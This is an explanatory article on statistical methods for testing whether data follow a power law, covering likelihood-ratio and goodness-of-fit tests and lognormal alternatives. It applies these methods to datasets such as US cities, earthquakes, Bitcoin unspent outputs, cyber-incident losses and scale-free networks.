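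Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but Not Power-Law Distributed*, point out that λ cannot be negative, so the pure power law sits at the edge of the larger family. In about half of all large samples from a true power law, the best λ and R are both zero, so the usual chi-squared p-value is twice as large as it should be. The chi-squared theory has a worse flaw for the exponential cutoff, because it relies on the mean of x, which is infinite when the exponent is 2 or less. It also needs a finite variance, which most claimed power laws don't have.

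### The lognormal and the cost of choosing wrongly

The local slope of a lognormal density on logarithmic axes is

−1 − (ln x − μ) / σ²

With μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the slope steepens only from −1.60 at x = 15 to −2.75 at x = 1,500. Suppose a researcher sees only the range from 15 to 150, where about 92% of the values above 15 lie, and chooses the power law that puts the same share of the tail above 150. Its exponent is 2.09. The two distributions then diverge as follows:

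| Size x | Local slope of the lognormal | Tail values above x, lognormal | Tail values above x, power law | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1.60 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 150 | −2.18 | 8.1% | 8.1% | none |
| 1,500 | −2.75 | 0.20% | 0.66% | 3.3 times |
| 15,000 | −3.33 | 0.0014% | 0.053% | 38 times |

In a tail of 100 observations, both distributions predict fewer than one value above 1,500, so the data would provide almost no evidence about the range where the two differ.

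The choice between two distributions that fit equally well matters a lot for predicting rare events, such as large earthquakes or meteor impacts, that lie far beyond the data. Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that it may not matter for other purposes. Insurers face this problem. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) collected about 150 cyber incidents that hit several companies at once and found a power law plausible. They extrapolated to an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020–2024, and expect one about every 206 years. The last row of the table is also 100 times beyond the matched range. An error as large as the one in that row would turn 206 years into about 7,800, and with 150 observations the goodness-of-fit test would usually miss it.

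### How a lognormal can become a power law

The lognormal density above a cutoff can be rewritten as a power law multiplied by a bend:

p(x) ∝ (x / x_min)^(−α) · exp(−β · ln²(x / x_min))

Here α = 1 + (ln x_min − μ)/σ² and β = 1/(2σ²). If σ grows and μ falls so that α stays fixed, β shrinks towards zero and the bend disappears. A lognormal can therefore approximate a power law arbitrarily closely.

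For example, a lognormal with μ = −150 and σ = 10 has an exponent of 2.5 at a cutoff of 1, and its slope steepens by only 0.023 for each tenfold rise in x. Its median would be about 10^(−65), which is absurd for cities or citations but doesn't affect the comparison, which uses only the tail. Pueyo (2014), in *Algorithm for the maximum likelihood estimation of the parameters*, recommends fitting one parameter for the exponent and one for the distance from the power law, because μ and σ diverge as the lognormal approaches a power law.

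A lognormal can imitate a power law without such extreme values. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, calculate that with σ = 3.4 the "apparent exponent" varies by no more than 0.3 over a thousandfold range. The local slope changes twice as fast, steepening by 0.6 over that range, but even that is hard to see in a noisy tail.

### What this does to Vuong's test

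Vuong's p-value suits a comparison with the exponential, which doesn't contain the power law. The lognormal and the stretched exponential both contain it in the limit. Baquero and Menezes conclude that for these two rivals the sign of R is fixed in advance and only its size is informative. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) reports that the lognormal won all eleven of its comparisons. By this reasoning the wins were expected, and the evidence is in the size of R.

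R should never be positive when a power law is compared with a lognormal fitted to the same tail. A positive value means that the software stopped before it reached the lognormal's power-law limit or excluded that limit from its search. In the simulations that Clauset and colleagues ran, R became more and more positive for samples from a true power law, so their lognormal fits must have had one of these problems. Baquero and Menezes found the same problem in their own first lognormal fits, and correcting it changed the comparisons they reported.

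*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) shows how such a result can mislead. It compares the two distributions for the sizes of cascades among AI agents and reports an R of 0.22 with a p-value of 0.030, which it interprets as marginal support for the power law. An R of 0.22 means that the data are only 1.25 times as probable under the power law. The p-value is small because the fitted curves nearly coincide, which makes σ tiny (about 0.001, judging by the reported errors). Even a negligible R is then larger than its standard deviation and appears significant.

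If the software finds the best lognormal, the p-value is instead too large. Suppose the fitted bend β is small and lies z standard errors above zero. With many independent observations and a fixed cutoff, |R| is about z²/2 and σ√n is about z, so the normalised ratio is about z/2. Vuong's test therefore gives a p-value below 0.1 only when z is above 3.3, whereas the chi-squared test does so when z is above 1.65. Since z grows with the square root of the sample size, Vuong's test needs about four times as much data to detect the same slight bend.

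The test can also declare a winner too often when one model has many more parameters than the other. Shi (2015), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*, compared a regression with 15 explanatory variables and one with a single variable, using 1,000 observations that both models fitted equally well. The test should have declared a winner 5% of the time, but it did so 31% of the time when the best fits were identical and 14% when they were nearly identical. Shi's modified test corrects R for its bias, adjusts the standard deviation and gets the critical value by simulation. The proof assumes that the best-fitting parameters lie inside their allowed range, so it doesn't directly cover a power law at the edge of the lognormal family.

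### A more powerful test

Malevergne and colleagues use a test designed to distinguish a power law from a lognormal tail. Taking logarithms turns the power law into an exponential distribution and the lognormal tail into the upper part of a bell curve. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1 for the exponential distribution and below 1 for the upper part of the bell curve. The test computes this ratio for ln(x/x_min) and rejects the power law if it is too far below 1.

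This is the uniformly most powerful unbiased test, meaning no other unbiased test with the same rate of false rejections detects a lognormal more often. For the lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2 above a fixed cutoff of 15, it starts to reject the power law at roughly 100 tail observations, using a threshold of 0.1, while Vuong's test needs roughly 300 and the goodness-of-fit test about 580.

The ten invented values have a coefficient of 0.96, which is typical for ten draws from a true power law. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (Corral and González, 2018) explains how to get critical values without special tables. A computer draws many samples of the same size from an exponential distribution and records the coefficient for each. If the observed coefficient is below the 5th percentile, the test rejects the power law in favor of the lognormal. If it is above the 95th,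 the test also rejects the power law, but the lognormal fits no better.

The test can't confirm a power law because, as Corral and González put it, a researcher "never rejects a log-normal", only one that differs from its power-law limit. Malevergne and colleagues treat a large p-value as establishing that the thousand or so largest US cities follow a power law. It is safer to conclude that any bend in the distribution of those cities was too slight to detect. Corral and González also run the test at successive cutoffs to find where the lognormal stops improving the fit. They warn that the result can cross the critical value erratically, which leaves some room for judgement in choosing the cutoff.

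### Simulated references and held-out data

The coefficient test assumes independent observations and a fixed cutoff. Researchers who can't make these assumptions can instead simulate how much the rival gains when the power law is true. They draw synthetic samples from the fitted power law, fit both distributions to each sample and record R. The rival has an advantage only if its gain on the real data is larger than its gains on the synthetic data.

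Baquero and Menezes compared the two fits on 99 simulated samples that had true power-law tails and the same grouping of payments into transactions as real Bitcoin data. The lognormal's largest gain in log-likelihood was 3.8, so data from a true power law can, by chance, be about 45 times as probable under the best lognormal as under the best power law. When payments within a transaction were strongly correlated, the largest gain was 4.8. In the real data, the gain was 3.1 at one of the eight dates they studied, which they don't count as evidence by itself, and 598 at another. The largest gain in only 99 samples has no exact error rate, but 598 is so far above it that this hardly matters.

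Held-out prediction compares distributions by how well they predict data not used to fit them. A more flexible family has no built-in advantage, because a parameter that fits noise makes predictions worse. Baquero and Menezes split the transactions into five groups. They chose the cutoff and fitted each distribution on four groups, then measured the average log-likelihood per observation on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. Keeping whole transactions together matters, because otherwise related payments would appear in both the fitting and test data. They had picked the list of candidate cutoffs using all the data, so the comparison wasn't fully out of sample.

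This method cannot always separate the power law from its rivals. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) used keystroke logs from argumentative essays in English to compare distributions for the size of revisions, and scored them on essays left out of the fit. For revisions of at least 100 characters, the power law fit clearly better than the exponential, but not clearly better than the lognormal or the power law with a cutoff. Held-out data also come from the same range as the data used for the fit, so even a clear win is weak evidence about values 100 times larger.

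### Bayesian comparison and parameter counts

A Bayesian comparison averages each family's likelihood over all plausible parameter values, whereas a likelihood ratio uses only the best-fitting values. Parameter values that fit poorly lower a family's average, so the lognormal's flexibility doesn't guarantee it a higher average than the power law. The ratio of the two averages is called a Bayes factor.

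The drawback is that the answer depends on which parameter values count as plausible. *The baseline for response latency distributions* (2009), which compares tails of reaction times, allows power-law exponents only between 1 and 6 and deliberately sets the limits to favour the rivals of its own theory, which is a good safeguard. The choice is especially awkward for a lognormal near the power-law limit, where μ and σ can be arbitrarily large in magnitude and most of that parameter space gives almost the same curve.

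The Bayesian information criterion, used earlier to choose a cutoff, is a simpler approximation that adds a penalty for each parameter. *Truncated lognormal distributions and scaling* (2019) shows for population clusters that the result can depend on how much of the data the models cover. In the tail alone, the power law has one parameter and the lognormal has two, so the penalty favours the power law. Over a wider range, the power law must be combined with a lognormal for the smaller values, for a total of four parameters, so the penalty favours a single lognormal. The difference in log-likelihood is the same in both cases.

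*A complete data frame work for fitting power law distributions* (2014) fits models to whole data sets so that standard methods such as this criterion can compare them. But if the question is only about large events, a lognormal's fit to the small ones shouldn't count in its favor.

### When the statistics cannot decide

No test can cover every rival, because there are infinitely many. Clauset and colleagues add that a family of curves with enough parameters will almost always fit better than a power law. Researchers therefore have to use prior knowledge to choose which distributions to compare with the power law.

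Theory can help most when the candidate distributions fit almost equally well. Alstott and colleagues suggest asking which mechanism is plausible for the data. In the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, for example, a rich-get-richer process would favor a power law, while a physical limit on connections would favor an exponential cutoff. If a quantity is a product of many independent positive factors, the lognormal is the natural choice.

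Knowing the mechanism may not be enough to choose between a power law and its rivals, because small changes to the mechanism can produce different distributions. For example, random percentage growth can produce a lognormal without a floor and a power law with one, and Malevergne and colleagues note that adding even a tiny positive amount at each step can have the same effect as a floor. For town sizes, a researcher might therefore look for anything that keeps small towns from dying out, which doesn't require fitting a tail. But a very small addition would be hard to measure.

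A theory is more useful if it makes a prediction that its rivals don't share. If a system is at a critical point, the upper end of its power law should increase with the size of the system. Mikhaylovskiy tested this on the correlations between words in the essays, which follow a power law. The range of the correlations grew from about 37 words in the shortest essays to about 71 in the longest. This is better evidence for a critical point than a straight line on a log-log plot, although longer essays might have longer-range correlations for other reasons.

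If neither the data nor a theory can tell two distributions apart, a forecast should give the results of both. For the lognormal in the table and its matching power law, the forecast would be that between one in 72,000 and one in 1,900 tail values exceed 15,000.

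## What the tests found in real data

Clauset and colleagues applied their method to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, including earthquakes, surnames and book sales. The smallest has 103 observations and the largest 241 million. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test and seven failed. If all 24 had been true power laws, the test would have rejected two or three of them by chance at a threshold of 0.1.

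They then compared each power law with its rivals and graded the support for it:

- Good (1 data set): the power law fits and no rival they tried is plausible.
- Moderate (10): the power law fits, but other distributions are plausible too.
- With cutoff (10): a power law with an exponential cutoff clearly beats the pure one.
- None (3): the data probably don't follow a power law.

Of the data sets graded "with cutoff", six passed the goodness-of-fit test for a pure power law and four failed it. Solar flares got a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, yet adding a cutoff makes the flare data about 90 times as probable. The grade means only that a cutoff improves the fit. Clauset and colleagues published no goodness-of-fit test for the power law with a cutoff.

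### Reading two of the results

The US city data are the populations of 19,447 cities, towns and villages in the 2000 census, the largest with 8,009,000 people. The KS rule sets the lower cutoff at 52,460 people, with a bootstrap uncertainty of 11,880, which leaves 580 ± 177 places in the tail. The exponent is 2.37 with a standard error of 0.08. The p-value is 0.76, so the test does not rule out a power law for these places.

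For most rival distributions, the published comparison is the log likelihood ratio divided by its standard deviation, and a positive value favours the power law. The value for the exponential is 3.65, which rules it out. The values for the lognormal (−0.09) and the stretched exponential (0.20) are too close to zero to favour either side. For the power law with a cutoff, the published figure is the log likelihood ratio itself, −0.12, and its size is far below the 1.35 needed to show that a cutoff helps. The grade is moderate because a lognormal describes the 580 places about as well as a power law does.

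The places above the cutoff make up only 3% of the list but probably hold more than half of its people. Under the fitted law, they average about 194,000 residents each, for a total of about 113 million of the 175 million people in the data.

Several results cast doubt on the power-law fit to the earthquake data. The data cover 19,302 Californian earthquakes from 1910 to 1992, measured by the largest amplitude of ground motion. The fit has a lower cutoff of 794, and the 11,697 earthquakes in the tail range from there up to 63 million. The exponent is 1.64 with a standard error of 0.04, and the p-value is 0.00. The lognormal fits better than the power law by about 7 standard deviations, and adding an exponential cutoff to the power law makes the data about 40 billion times as probable. The lower cutoff has an uncertainty of 80,198, about a hundred times its value, so the KS rule must have chosen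 far higher cutoffs in some bootstrap samples.

The estimated exponent also looks too low. Amplitude rises tenfold with each unit of magnitude, while the number of earthquakes falls to about a tenth, so the Gutenberg-Richter law implies an exponent of about 2. The cutoff corresponds to magnitude 2.9. A catalogue that starts in 1910 probably misses many earthquakes that small, which would flatten the curve and lower the estimate.

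Aschwanden and Scholkmann call this fit invalid. They list five published or new estimates from the same catalogue, ranging from 1.64 to 3.04, although they suspect that the highest is a misprint. Corral and González used their own fitting method and found that Californian earthquakes follow a power law with no upper cutoff, while earthquakes worldwide follow one power law and then a second with a different exponent. Aftershocks depend on one another, which complicates all these results.

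### How much of the data the power law covers

The table gives the share of each data set that its fitted power law covers, which is the tail count divided by the total. It also gives the width of the tail, which is the largest value divided by the cutoff. A p-value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

| Quantity | Tail / total | Share covered | Largest value ÷ cutoff | Exponent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
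| **Good** | | | | | |
| Word counts, *Moby-Dick* | 2,958 / 18,855 | 16% | 2,000 | 1.95 | 0.49 |
| **Moderate** | | | | | |
| Intensity of wars | 70 / 115 | 61% | 180 | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| Followers of religions | 39 / 103 | 38% | 270 | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Customers hit by blackouts | 59 / 211 | 28% | 33 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| Sales of bestselling books | 139 / 633 | 22% | 8 | 3.7 | 0.66 |
| Sightings of bird species | 66 / 591 | 11% | 21 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
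| Interactions of yeast proteins | 204 / 1,846 | 11% | 11 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 547 / 9,101 | 6% | 230 | 2.4 | 0.68 |
| Populations of US cities | 580 / 19,447 | 3% | 150 | 2.37 | 0.76 |
| Citations of papers | 3,455 / 415,229 | 0.8% | 56 | 3.16 | 0.20 |
| Papers per mathematician | 988 / 401,445 | 0.2% | 11 | 4.3 | 0.90 |
| **With cutoff** | | | | | |
| Californian earthquakes | 11,697 / 19,302 | 61% | 79,000 | 1.64 | 0.00 |
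| Mammal species per genus | 233 / 509 | 46% | 14 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Hits to websites | 50,981 / 119,724 | 43% | 65,000 | 1.81 | 0.00 |
| Solar flares | 1,711 / 12,773 | 13% | 720 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| US surnames | 239 / 2,753 | 9% | 22 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Email address books | 196 / 4,581 | 4% | 6 | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| Links between Internet networks | 770 / 22,688 | 3% | 120 | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Wildfires | 521 / 203,785 | 0.3% | unclear | 2.2 | 0.05 |
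| Telephone calls received | 102,592 / 51,360,423 | 0.2% | 3,100 | 2.09 | 0.63 |
| Links to websites | 28,986 / 241,428,853 | 0.01% | 330 | 2.34 | 0.00 |
| **None** | | | | | |
| Net worth of the richest Americans | 302 / 400 | 76% | 51 | 2.3 | 0.00 |
| Links in a bacterium's metabolism | 748 / 1,641 | 46% | 120 | 2.8 | 0.00 |
| Sizes of web files | 6,794 / 226,386 | 3% | 300 | 2.48 | 0.00 |

(For wildfires, the published maximum is smaller than the cutoff, so the two figures must be in different units.)

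In the median data set, the fitted power law covers about 11% of the data. The highest coverage is 76%, for the net worth of the 400 richest people, but that fit failed the test, and the list is already the tail of a much larger distribution. Among the data sets that passed, the highest coverage is 61%, for wars.

Larger data sets tend to have a smaller share of their observations in the tail. The six sets with more than 200,000 observations all have 3% or less there, while the seven with fewer than 1,000 all have at least 11%. Part of the reason is that short lists often leave out small cases, as a list of bestsellers does. But a gradually curving distribution would also produce this pattern, because more data make the curve easier to detect and push the KS rule towards a higher cutoff.

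Many of the tails are also narrow. The tail for email address books spans a factor of 6, and the one for book sales spans a factor of 8. Aschwanden and Scholkmann, who measured the ranges slightly differently, found that only five of the 24 tails span a factor of 1,000 or more. Four of those five have the grade "with cutoff".

The choice of range affects the exponent too. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) refitted nine of the data sets and agreed with the 2009 exponents for only four. It attributes the differences to the range fitted, not the fitting method. For US cities, the five estimates that Aschwanden and Scholkmann list run from 1.59 to 2.37. The fitted law has an infinite mean at 1.59 and a finite mean at 2.37.

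### Small tails and the one good grade

Eight of the ten data sets graded moderate have 580 or fewer observations in the tail, and four have fewer than 100. By the rough calculation given earlier, the test needs about 580 tail observations to reject a typical lognormal, so it would often have missed one in these eight. Of the five data sets with more than 5,000 tail observations, four failed the test. For the fifth, telephone calls, a power law with a cutoff fits clearly better than a pure one.

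The good grade for *Moby-Dick* is also less secure than it looks. Its comparison with the lognormal was a tie, as it was for citations, which got a moderate grade. The main difference is that the ratio was slightly positive for *Moby-Dick* and slightly negative for citations. A positive ratio here is a sign that the lognormal was not fully fitted, as in the 2009 simulations. The ratio for the stretched exponential, which also contains the power law, is positive in 14 of the 24 data sets. *Moby-Dick* probably belongs with the moderate cases, though it is one of the strongest of them, because a p-value of 0.49 from 2,958 words is much better evidence than 0.42 from 39 religions.

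Even in *Moby-Dick*, the power law holds only for words that occur at least seven times, which make up 16% of the vocabulary. *Marshall-Olkin Extended Zipf Distribution* (2013) reports that nearly 75% of the distinct words occur three times or fewer. When it fitted a power law to all the words, the exponent was 1.78, compared with 1.95 above the cutoff, and adding one parameter reduced the chi-squared measure of misfit by 80%. *Beyond the Power Law* (2023) found the same cutoff and exponent as the 2009 study, and joined several power laws with different exponents to describe the whole book.

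Two studies claim a power law over the full range of word counts. *Exploring the Zipf Distribution Through the Lens of Mixtures* (2025) fitted one to each of the novel's 135 chapters, starting at words that occur once. The KS test rejected none of the fits at the 0.05 level and only one at 0.10. At the 0.10 level, a sound test should reject a true power law in 13 or 14 of 135 chapters, so this one was probably too lenient. The study used R's standard KS function, which does not by itself adjust for the exponent being estimated from the same data.

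In *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2015) tested three versions of Zipf's law on more than 30,000 texts from the online library Project Gutenberg. One version, a power law in the survival function with the exponent as its only adjustable parameter, fitted more than 40% of the texts over the full range of word counts, from one up to the count of the most frequent word. If the law were true of every text, about 95% would pass at the significance level they used, so it can't hold for all of them. Short texts also pass more easily. Still, this result is the main counterexample to the rule that a power law covers only the tail.

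### Bitcoin's unspent outputs

Baquero and Menezes applied the recipe to far more data, taken from Bitcoin's ledger, and adapted it where the data violated its assumptions. The ledger records outputs rather than account balances. An output is a fixed amount that one transaction creates and a later one can spend, and the unspent outputs at any moment hold practically all bitcoins. Baquero and Menezes reconstructed every unspent output at eight dates from September 2012 to June 2025, when there were 169.9 million. They fixed their analysis plan before running any tests and recorded every later change. One person can own many outputs, so the study doesn't measure how wealth is distributed among people.

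Each output is worth a whole number of satoshis, of which 100 million make one bitcoin. The smallest cutoff was about 680,000 satoshis, so the gaps between whole numbers had almost no effect on the fitted exponents. Round amounts were a bigger concern. Exact multiples of 0.01 bitcoin make up 17% to 70% of the tails. In 2012, 12% of the outputs above 1 bitcoin were worth exactly 50, mostly early mining rewards that nobody had spent. Baquero and Menezes removed the round amounts and refitted, and the KS distance was still at least four times what a true power law would give. (For 2012, too few values remained for this check.)

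Exact values matter because binning can hide a poor fit. *Bitcoin's Power Law*, an earlier preprint by the same researchers, used balances sorted into nine size ranges and didn't reject the power law for 2025. They now attribute that result to the binning, which left only 74 observations in the tail.

Several cutoffs were often almost equally good by the KS rule. In December 2017, cutoffs of 1.0, 0.078 and 0.0073 bitcoin had KS distances within 0.0011 of one another, although the largest of the three tails had 17 times as many outputs as the smallest. The exponents were 1.68, 1.61 and 1.53 respectively. Because of such near-ties, Baquero and Menezes kept the 16 best candidates at each date and chose among them again in every bootstrap round. They chose each of the three cutoffs above in about a quarter of the rounds.

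Outputs of the same transaction are also related, because wallets and exchanges often pay out similar amounts together. Each of the 2,500 bootstrap rounds therefore drew whole transactions instead of single outputs, and then replaced the values above the cutoff with draws from the fitted power law. These are the results:

| Date | Cutoff (bitcoins) | Share of outputs in the tail | Share of bitcoins in the tail | Exponent | KS distance ÷ typical synthetic distance | Predicted outputs larger than the whole supply |
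|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012 | 170 | 0.27% | 53% | 2.07 | 6.3 | 0.05 |
| May 2014 | 0.01 | 31% | 99.9% | 1.46 | 42 | 204 |
| Feb 2016 | 1.02 | 1.7% | 96% | 1.62 | 9.1 | 21 |
| Dec 2017 | 1.00 | 1.2% | 93% | 1.68 | 11 | 9.3 |
| Oct 2019 | 1.01 | 1.3% | 93% | 1.71 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Sep 2021 | 1.02 | 1.1% | 93% | 1.68 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Jul 2023 | 1.01 | 0.9% | 90% | 1.76 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Jun 2025 | 0.08 | 3.5% | 98% | 1.70 | 10 | 8.7 |

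The test rejected the power law at every date. No synthetic sample was as far from its fitted law as the real data were. The ratio of 42 for May 2014 is partly an artefact of dependence among the outputs. At that date, 58% of the tail outputs shared a transaction with another tail output, and one transaction had 1,985 tail outputs. When Baquero and Menezes gave the synthetic values the same correlation within transactions, the ratio fell to 21. The p-value was still the smallest possible at all eight dates.

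With this much data a rejection is expected, but the misfit is also large. The KS distances range from 0.031 to 0.076, so at the size where the fit is worst, the law misstates the share of the tail above that size by 3 to 8 percentage points. The data follow the fitted line over a factor of 10 to 100 in size and then drop below it. The largest outputs are about a hundred times rarer than the law predicts.

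The exponent also changes with the cutoff, which can't happen in a true power law. In February 2016 it was 1.56 for outputs above 0.1 bitcoin, 1.76 above 1, 1.81 above 10 and 2.23 above 100. At the other dates it rises similarly, from about 1.5 to about 2.2, though at the later dates it dips between the cutoffs of 1 and 10 bitcoins. Sampling error can't explain changes this large, since each estimate uses more than 10,000 outputs.

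In the data for September 2012, this curvature made the KS rule's cutoff and exponent rise with sample size. A sample of 17,620 outputs gave a cutoff of 0.47 bitcoin and an exponent of 1.53. About a million outputs gave 170 bitcoins and 2.07, and all 2.3 million gave 299 bitcoins and 2.13.

The last column of the table comes from extending the fitted law beyond the data. In June 2025 the supply was 19.9 million bitcoins, about 240 million times the cutoff. From the survival function, the probability that a tail output is larger than the supply is (240 million)^(−0.695), or about 1.5 in a million. The tail had 5.9 million outputs, so under the fitted law about nine of them would each be larger than the entire supply. At every date except 2012, the fitted exponent is below 2, so the law has an infinite mean and extrapolates badly.

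The limited supply, though, does not explain why the test rejected the power law. From 2014 onwards, outputs above about 1,000 bitcoins, where the supply limit starts to matter, make up at most 0.3% of the tail, so removing them would change the KS distance by at most 0.003. On most dates, the largest gap between the data and the power law is at 50 bitcoins or below.

A lognormal, a stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cutoff all fit better than the pure power law, but none fits best at every date. At two dates, Baquero and Menezes also gave the lognormal and the power law with an exponential cutoff their own lower cutoffs, and the goodness-of-fit test rejected both distributions.

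### Losses from cyber attacks

The study behind the 206-year forecast, by Henderson and colleagues, faced a shortage of data. Insurers worry about cyber incidents that hit many companies at once, but the best list of catastrophic ones has only 24 in 30 years. Henderson and colleagues therefore used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and had a language model, Google's Gemini, pick out claims that belonged to a shared incident. This produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. They checked 300 of the linked claims by hand and found four errors.

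Because insurance payouts have limits and so don't show the full loss, they measured an event's size by its number of victims, weighted to correct for years with fewer claims. Victim counts track losses only loosely. The four known billion-dollar events are all among the ten largest by this measure, but the costliest, the CrowdStrike outage, ranks third, and the attack on the software company CDK Global ranks seventh.

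The power law passed with a p-value of 0.52. Its exponent was 1.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. (The paper's formula for this step has 10^(−1.74), but the result comes from 10^(−0.74).) Neither the lognormal nor the power law with a cutoff fitted significantly better. Henderson and colleagues did not report a comparison with an exponential, the usual minimum check for a heavy tail.

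Passing the test with only about 150 events is weak evidence. With a fixed cutoff, the test would need roughly 160 to 960 tail observations to detect gaps as large as those in the Bitcoin data.

The forecast is even less certain than the fit. The figure of 206 years for an event 100 times larger than the MOVEit breach, the largest in the data, is the average of 10,000 bootstrap estimates with a standard deviation of 621 years. The model predicts an event ten times larger than MOVEit every 28 years, but the historical list contains nine in the 28 years from 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the historical losses came before 2005 and that victim counts are an imperfect measure of losses. Both points are fair, but they also make it hard to treat the forecast as a worst case, as the paper does.

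*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.33 to losses from attacks on cryptocurrency systems. It presents a KS distance of 0.150, with a p-value below 0.001, as support for the power law. If that is a goodness-of-fit p-value, this interpretation is backwards, because a value that low is strong evidence against the power law.

### Heavy tails and approximate scaling

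The evidence is much stronger for heavy tails than for power laws. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the exponential distribution in 21 of their 24 data sets, all except blackouts, religions and email address books. In the Bitcoin data, the exponential fits far worse than the power law at every date. Clauset and colleagues note that a network engineer planning for rare overloads may only need to know that the tail is heavy. The exact form matters more to someone trying to infer how the network grew.

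A power law can also be a useful approximation if its range and error are stated. Among Bitcoin outputs of at least 0.08 bitcoin in June 2025, a power law with an exponent of 1.70 predicts the share above any given size to within 3.1 percentage points. It is not suitable for the largest outputs, because it predicts 288 outputs larger than the actual maximum.

Some questions can be answered without fitting a distribution. Baquero and Menezes counted how bitcoins were divided among outputs of different sizes and found that outputs of 10 to 10,000 bitcoins held 82% of the supply in 2012 and 72% in 2025.

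## The dispute over scale-free networks

In 1999 Barabási and Albert reported that the degrees of nodes (their numbers of links) followed a power law in three real networks. They attributed this to preferential attachment, the rich-get-richer process described earlier, and argued that very different kinds of network share the pattern. Researchers call networks with this pattern scale-free. Holme (2019) recalls in *Rare and everywhere* that within a few years many papers claimed to have found new ones.

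Clauset, who had helped develop the standard method for testing for power laws, later applied it with Broido to almost a thousand networks and concluded that scale-free networks are rare. Voitalov and colleagues replied that they are not rare. The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as a power law.

### Why the exponent matters

In many models of epidemics, a disease dies out if its rate of transmission along a link, divided by the rate at which people recover, is below a threshold. A standard approximation for randomly linked networks puts the threshold at

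⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

which is the average degree divided by the average squared degree. If the exponent α is 3 or less, the average squared degree is infinite and the threshold is zero, so even a barely contagious disease can spread. For α below 3, an infinite network also holds together after losing any fixed share of its nodes at random, short of all of them. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) adds that such networks are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

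In a finite network, ⟨k²⟩ is finite because the degrees have a maximum. Suppose the degrees follow a power law with exponent α = 2.5 from 2 links upwards, and the largest degree grows with the number of nodes n as n^(1/(α − 1)), the rate given earlier for independent observations. The threshold is then about 1/(2n^(1/3)), which is 5% for a thousand nodes and 0.5% for a million. If the links were placed at random instead, with the same average of about six per node, the threshold would be about 14% for a network of any size.

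### Nearly a thousand networks in six grades

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) took 928 data sets from the Index of Complex Networks, an online catalogue. About half are biological, a third are social or technological, and the rest are information or transport networks.

The recipe needs a single list of degrees, but many networks have several. In a directed network, such as web pages and their links, each node has a count of incoming links, a count of outgoing links and a total. Broido and Clauset therefore converted every data set into one or more simple graphs, each with one list of degrees, so a directed network gives three graphs. They dropped graphs with an average degree below 2 or above the square root of the number of nodes, which they considered too sparse or too dense to be scale-free. This left 3,662 of the 18,448 graphs. Three data sets produced more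 than 90% of the graphs dropped as too sparse.

They fitted a power law to each graph, ran the bootstrap test and compared the power law with four rivals. They then gave each data set grades based on how many of its graphs passed. A data set can receive the Super-Weak grade without the next two, and vice versa.

| Grade | What a data set needs | Share | Share without fungal networks | Share in the 2018 preprint |
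|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half of the graphs | 46% | 65% | 52% |
| Weakest | A p-value of at least 0.1 in at least half of the graphs | 29% | 40% | 33% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% | 27% | 24% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half of the graphs | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of the graphs and Super-Weak in at least 95% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
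| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% | about 29% | 43% |

The 52% figure for the weakest evidence, from the preprint Broido and Clauset (2018), refers to the Super-Weak grade. A data set can get that grade even if the power law fits badly, as long as rival distributions don't fit significantly better.

Fungal growth networks make up 28% of the collection, and all of them are graded Not Scale Free. Few people would expect these networks to have enormous hubs, because they spread across a surface. Without them, the share graded Not Scale Free falls from 49% to about 29%, but the share graded Strongest rises only from 4% to 5%.

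The results also differ by field. Among technological networks, 90% are Super-Weak, 28% are Strong and only 8% are Not Scale Free. Among biological networks, 63% are Not Scale Free, but 6% are Strongest, mostly metabolic networks. No social network is Strong, although 48% are Weakest. The social results are the least stable. The share of social networks graded Not Scale Free rose from 19% in the preprint to 50% in the published version, although the grading criteria hardly changed.

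### How strict the top grades are

The Strong and Strongest grades require an exponent between 2 and 3 as well as a good fit. Basic preferential attachment gives an exponent of exactly 3 in the limit, so the estimate for a network that grew this way could easily fall outside the range. In the preprint, the share of networks graded Strong rose from 11% to 23% when the range was dropped and a better fit by a power law with a cutoff no longer counted against a network. Nearly all of the increase came from dropping the range.

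The Strongest grade can also exclude a directed network that grew by preferential attachment. If every new node makes the same number of links, the outgoing degrees are all equal, so one of the network's three graphs has no exponent between 2 and 3 and the network can't reach the required 90%. To test the effect of this requirement, Broido and Clauset let a single suitable graph qualify the whole data set. The top two grades then merge and cover 18% of the data sets, compared with 4% for the original Strongest grade.

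The comparisons with other distributions are harder to interpret. The lognormal fit better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, and the two tied in the rest. Broido and Clauset stress that the lognormal fits at least as well in 88% of cases. But a fully fitted lognormal should almost never fit worse, as explained earlier, so the 12% probably reflect incomplete fits. The exponential is a fairer comparison, and it fit better than the power law in 41% of data sets and worse in 33%. Many of these networks therefore don't seem to have a heavy tail, although the fungal networks may account for much of that.

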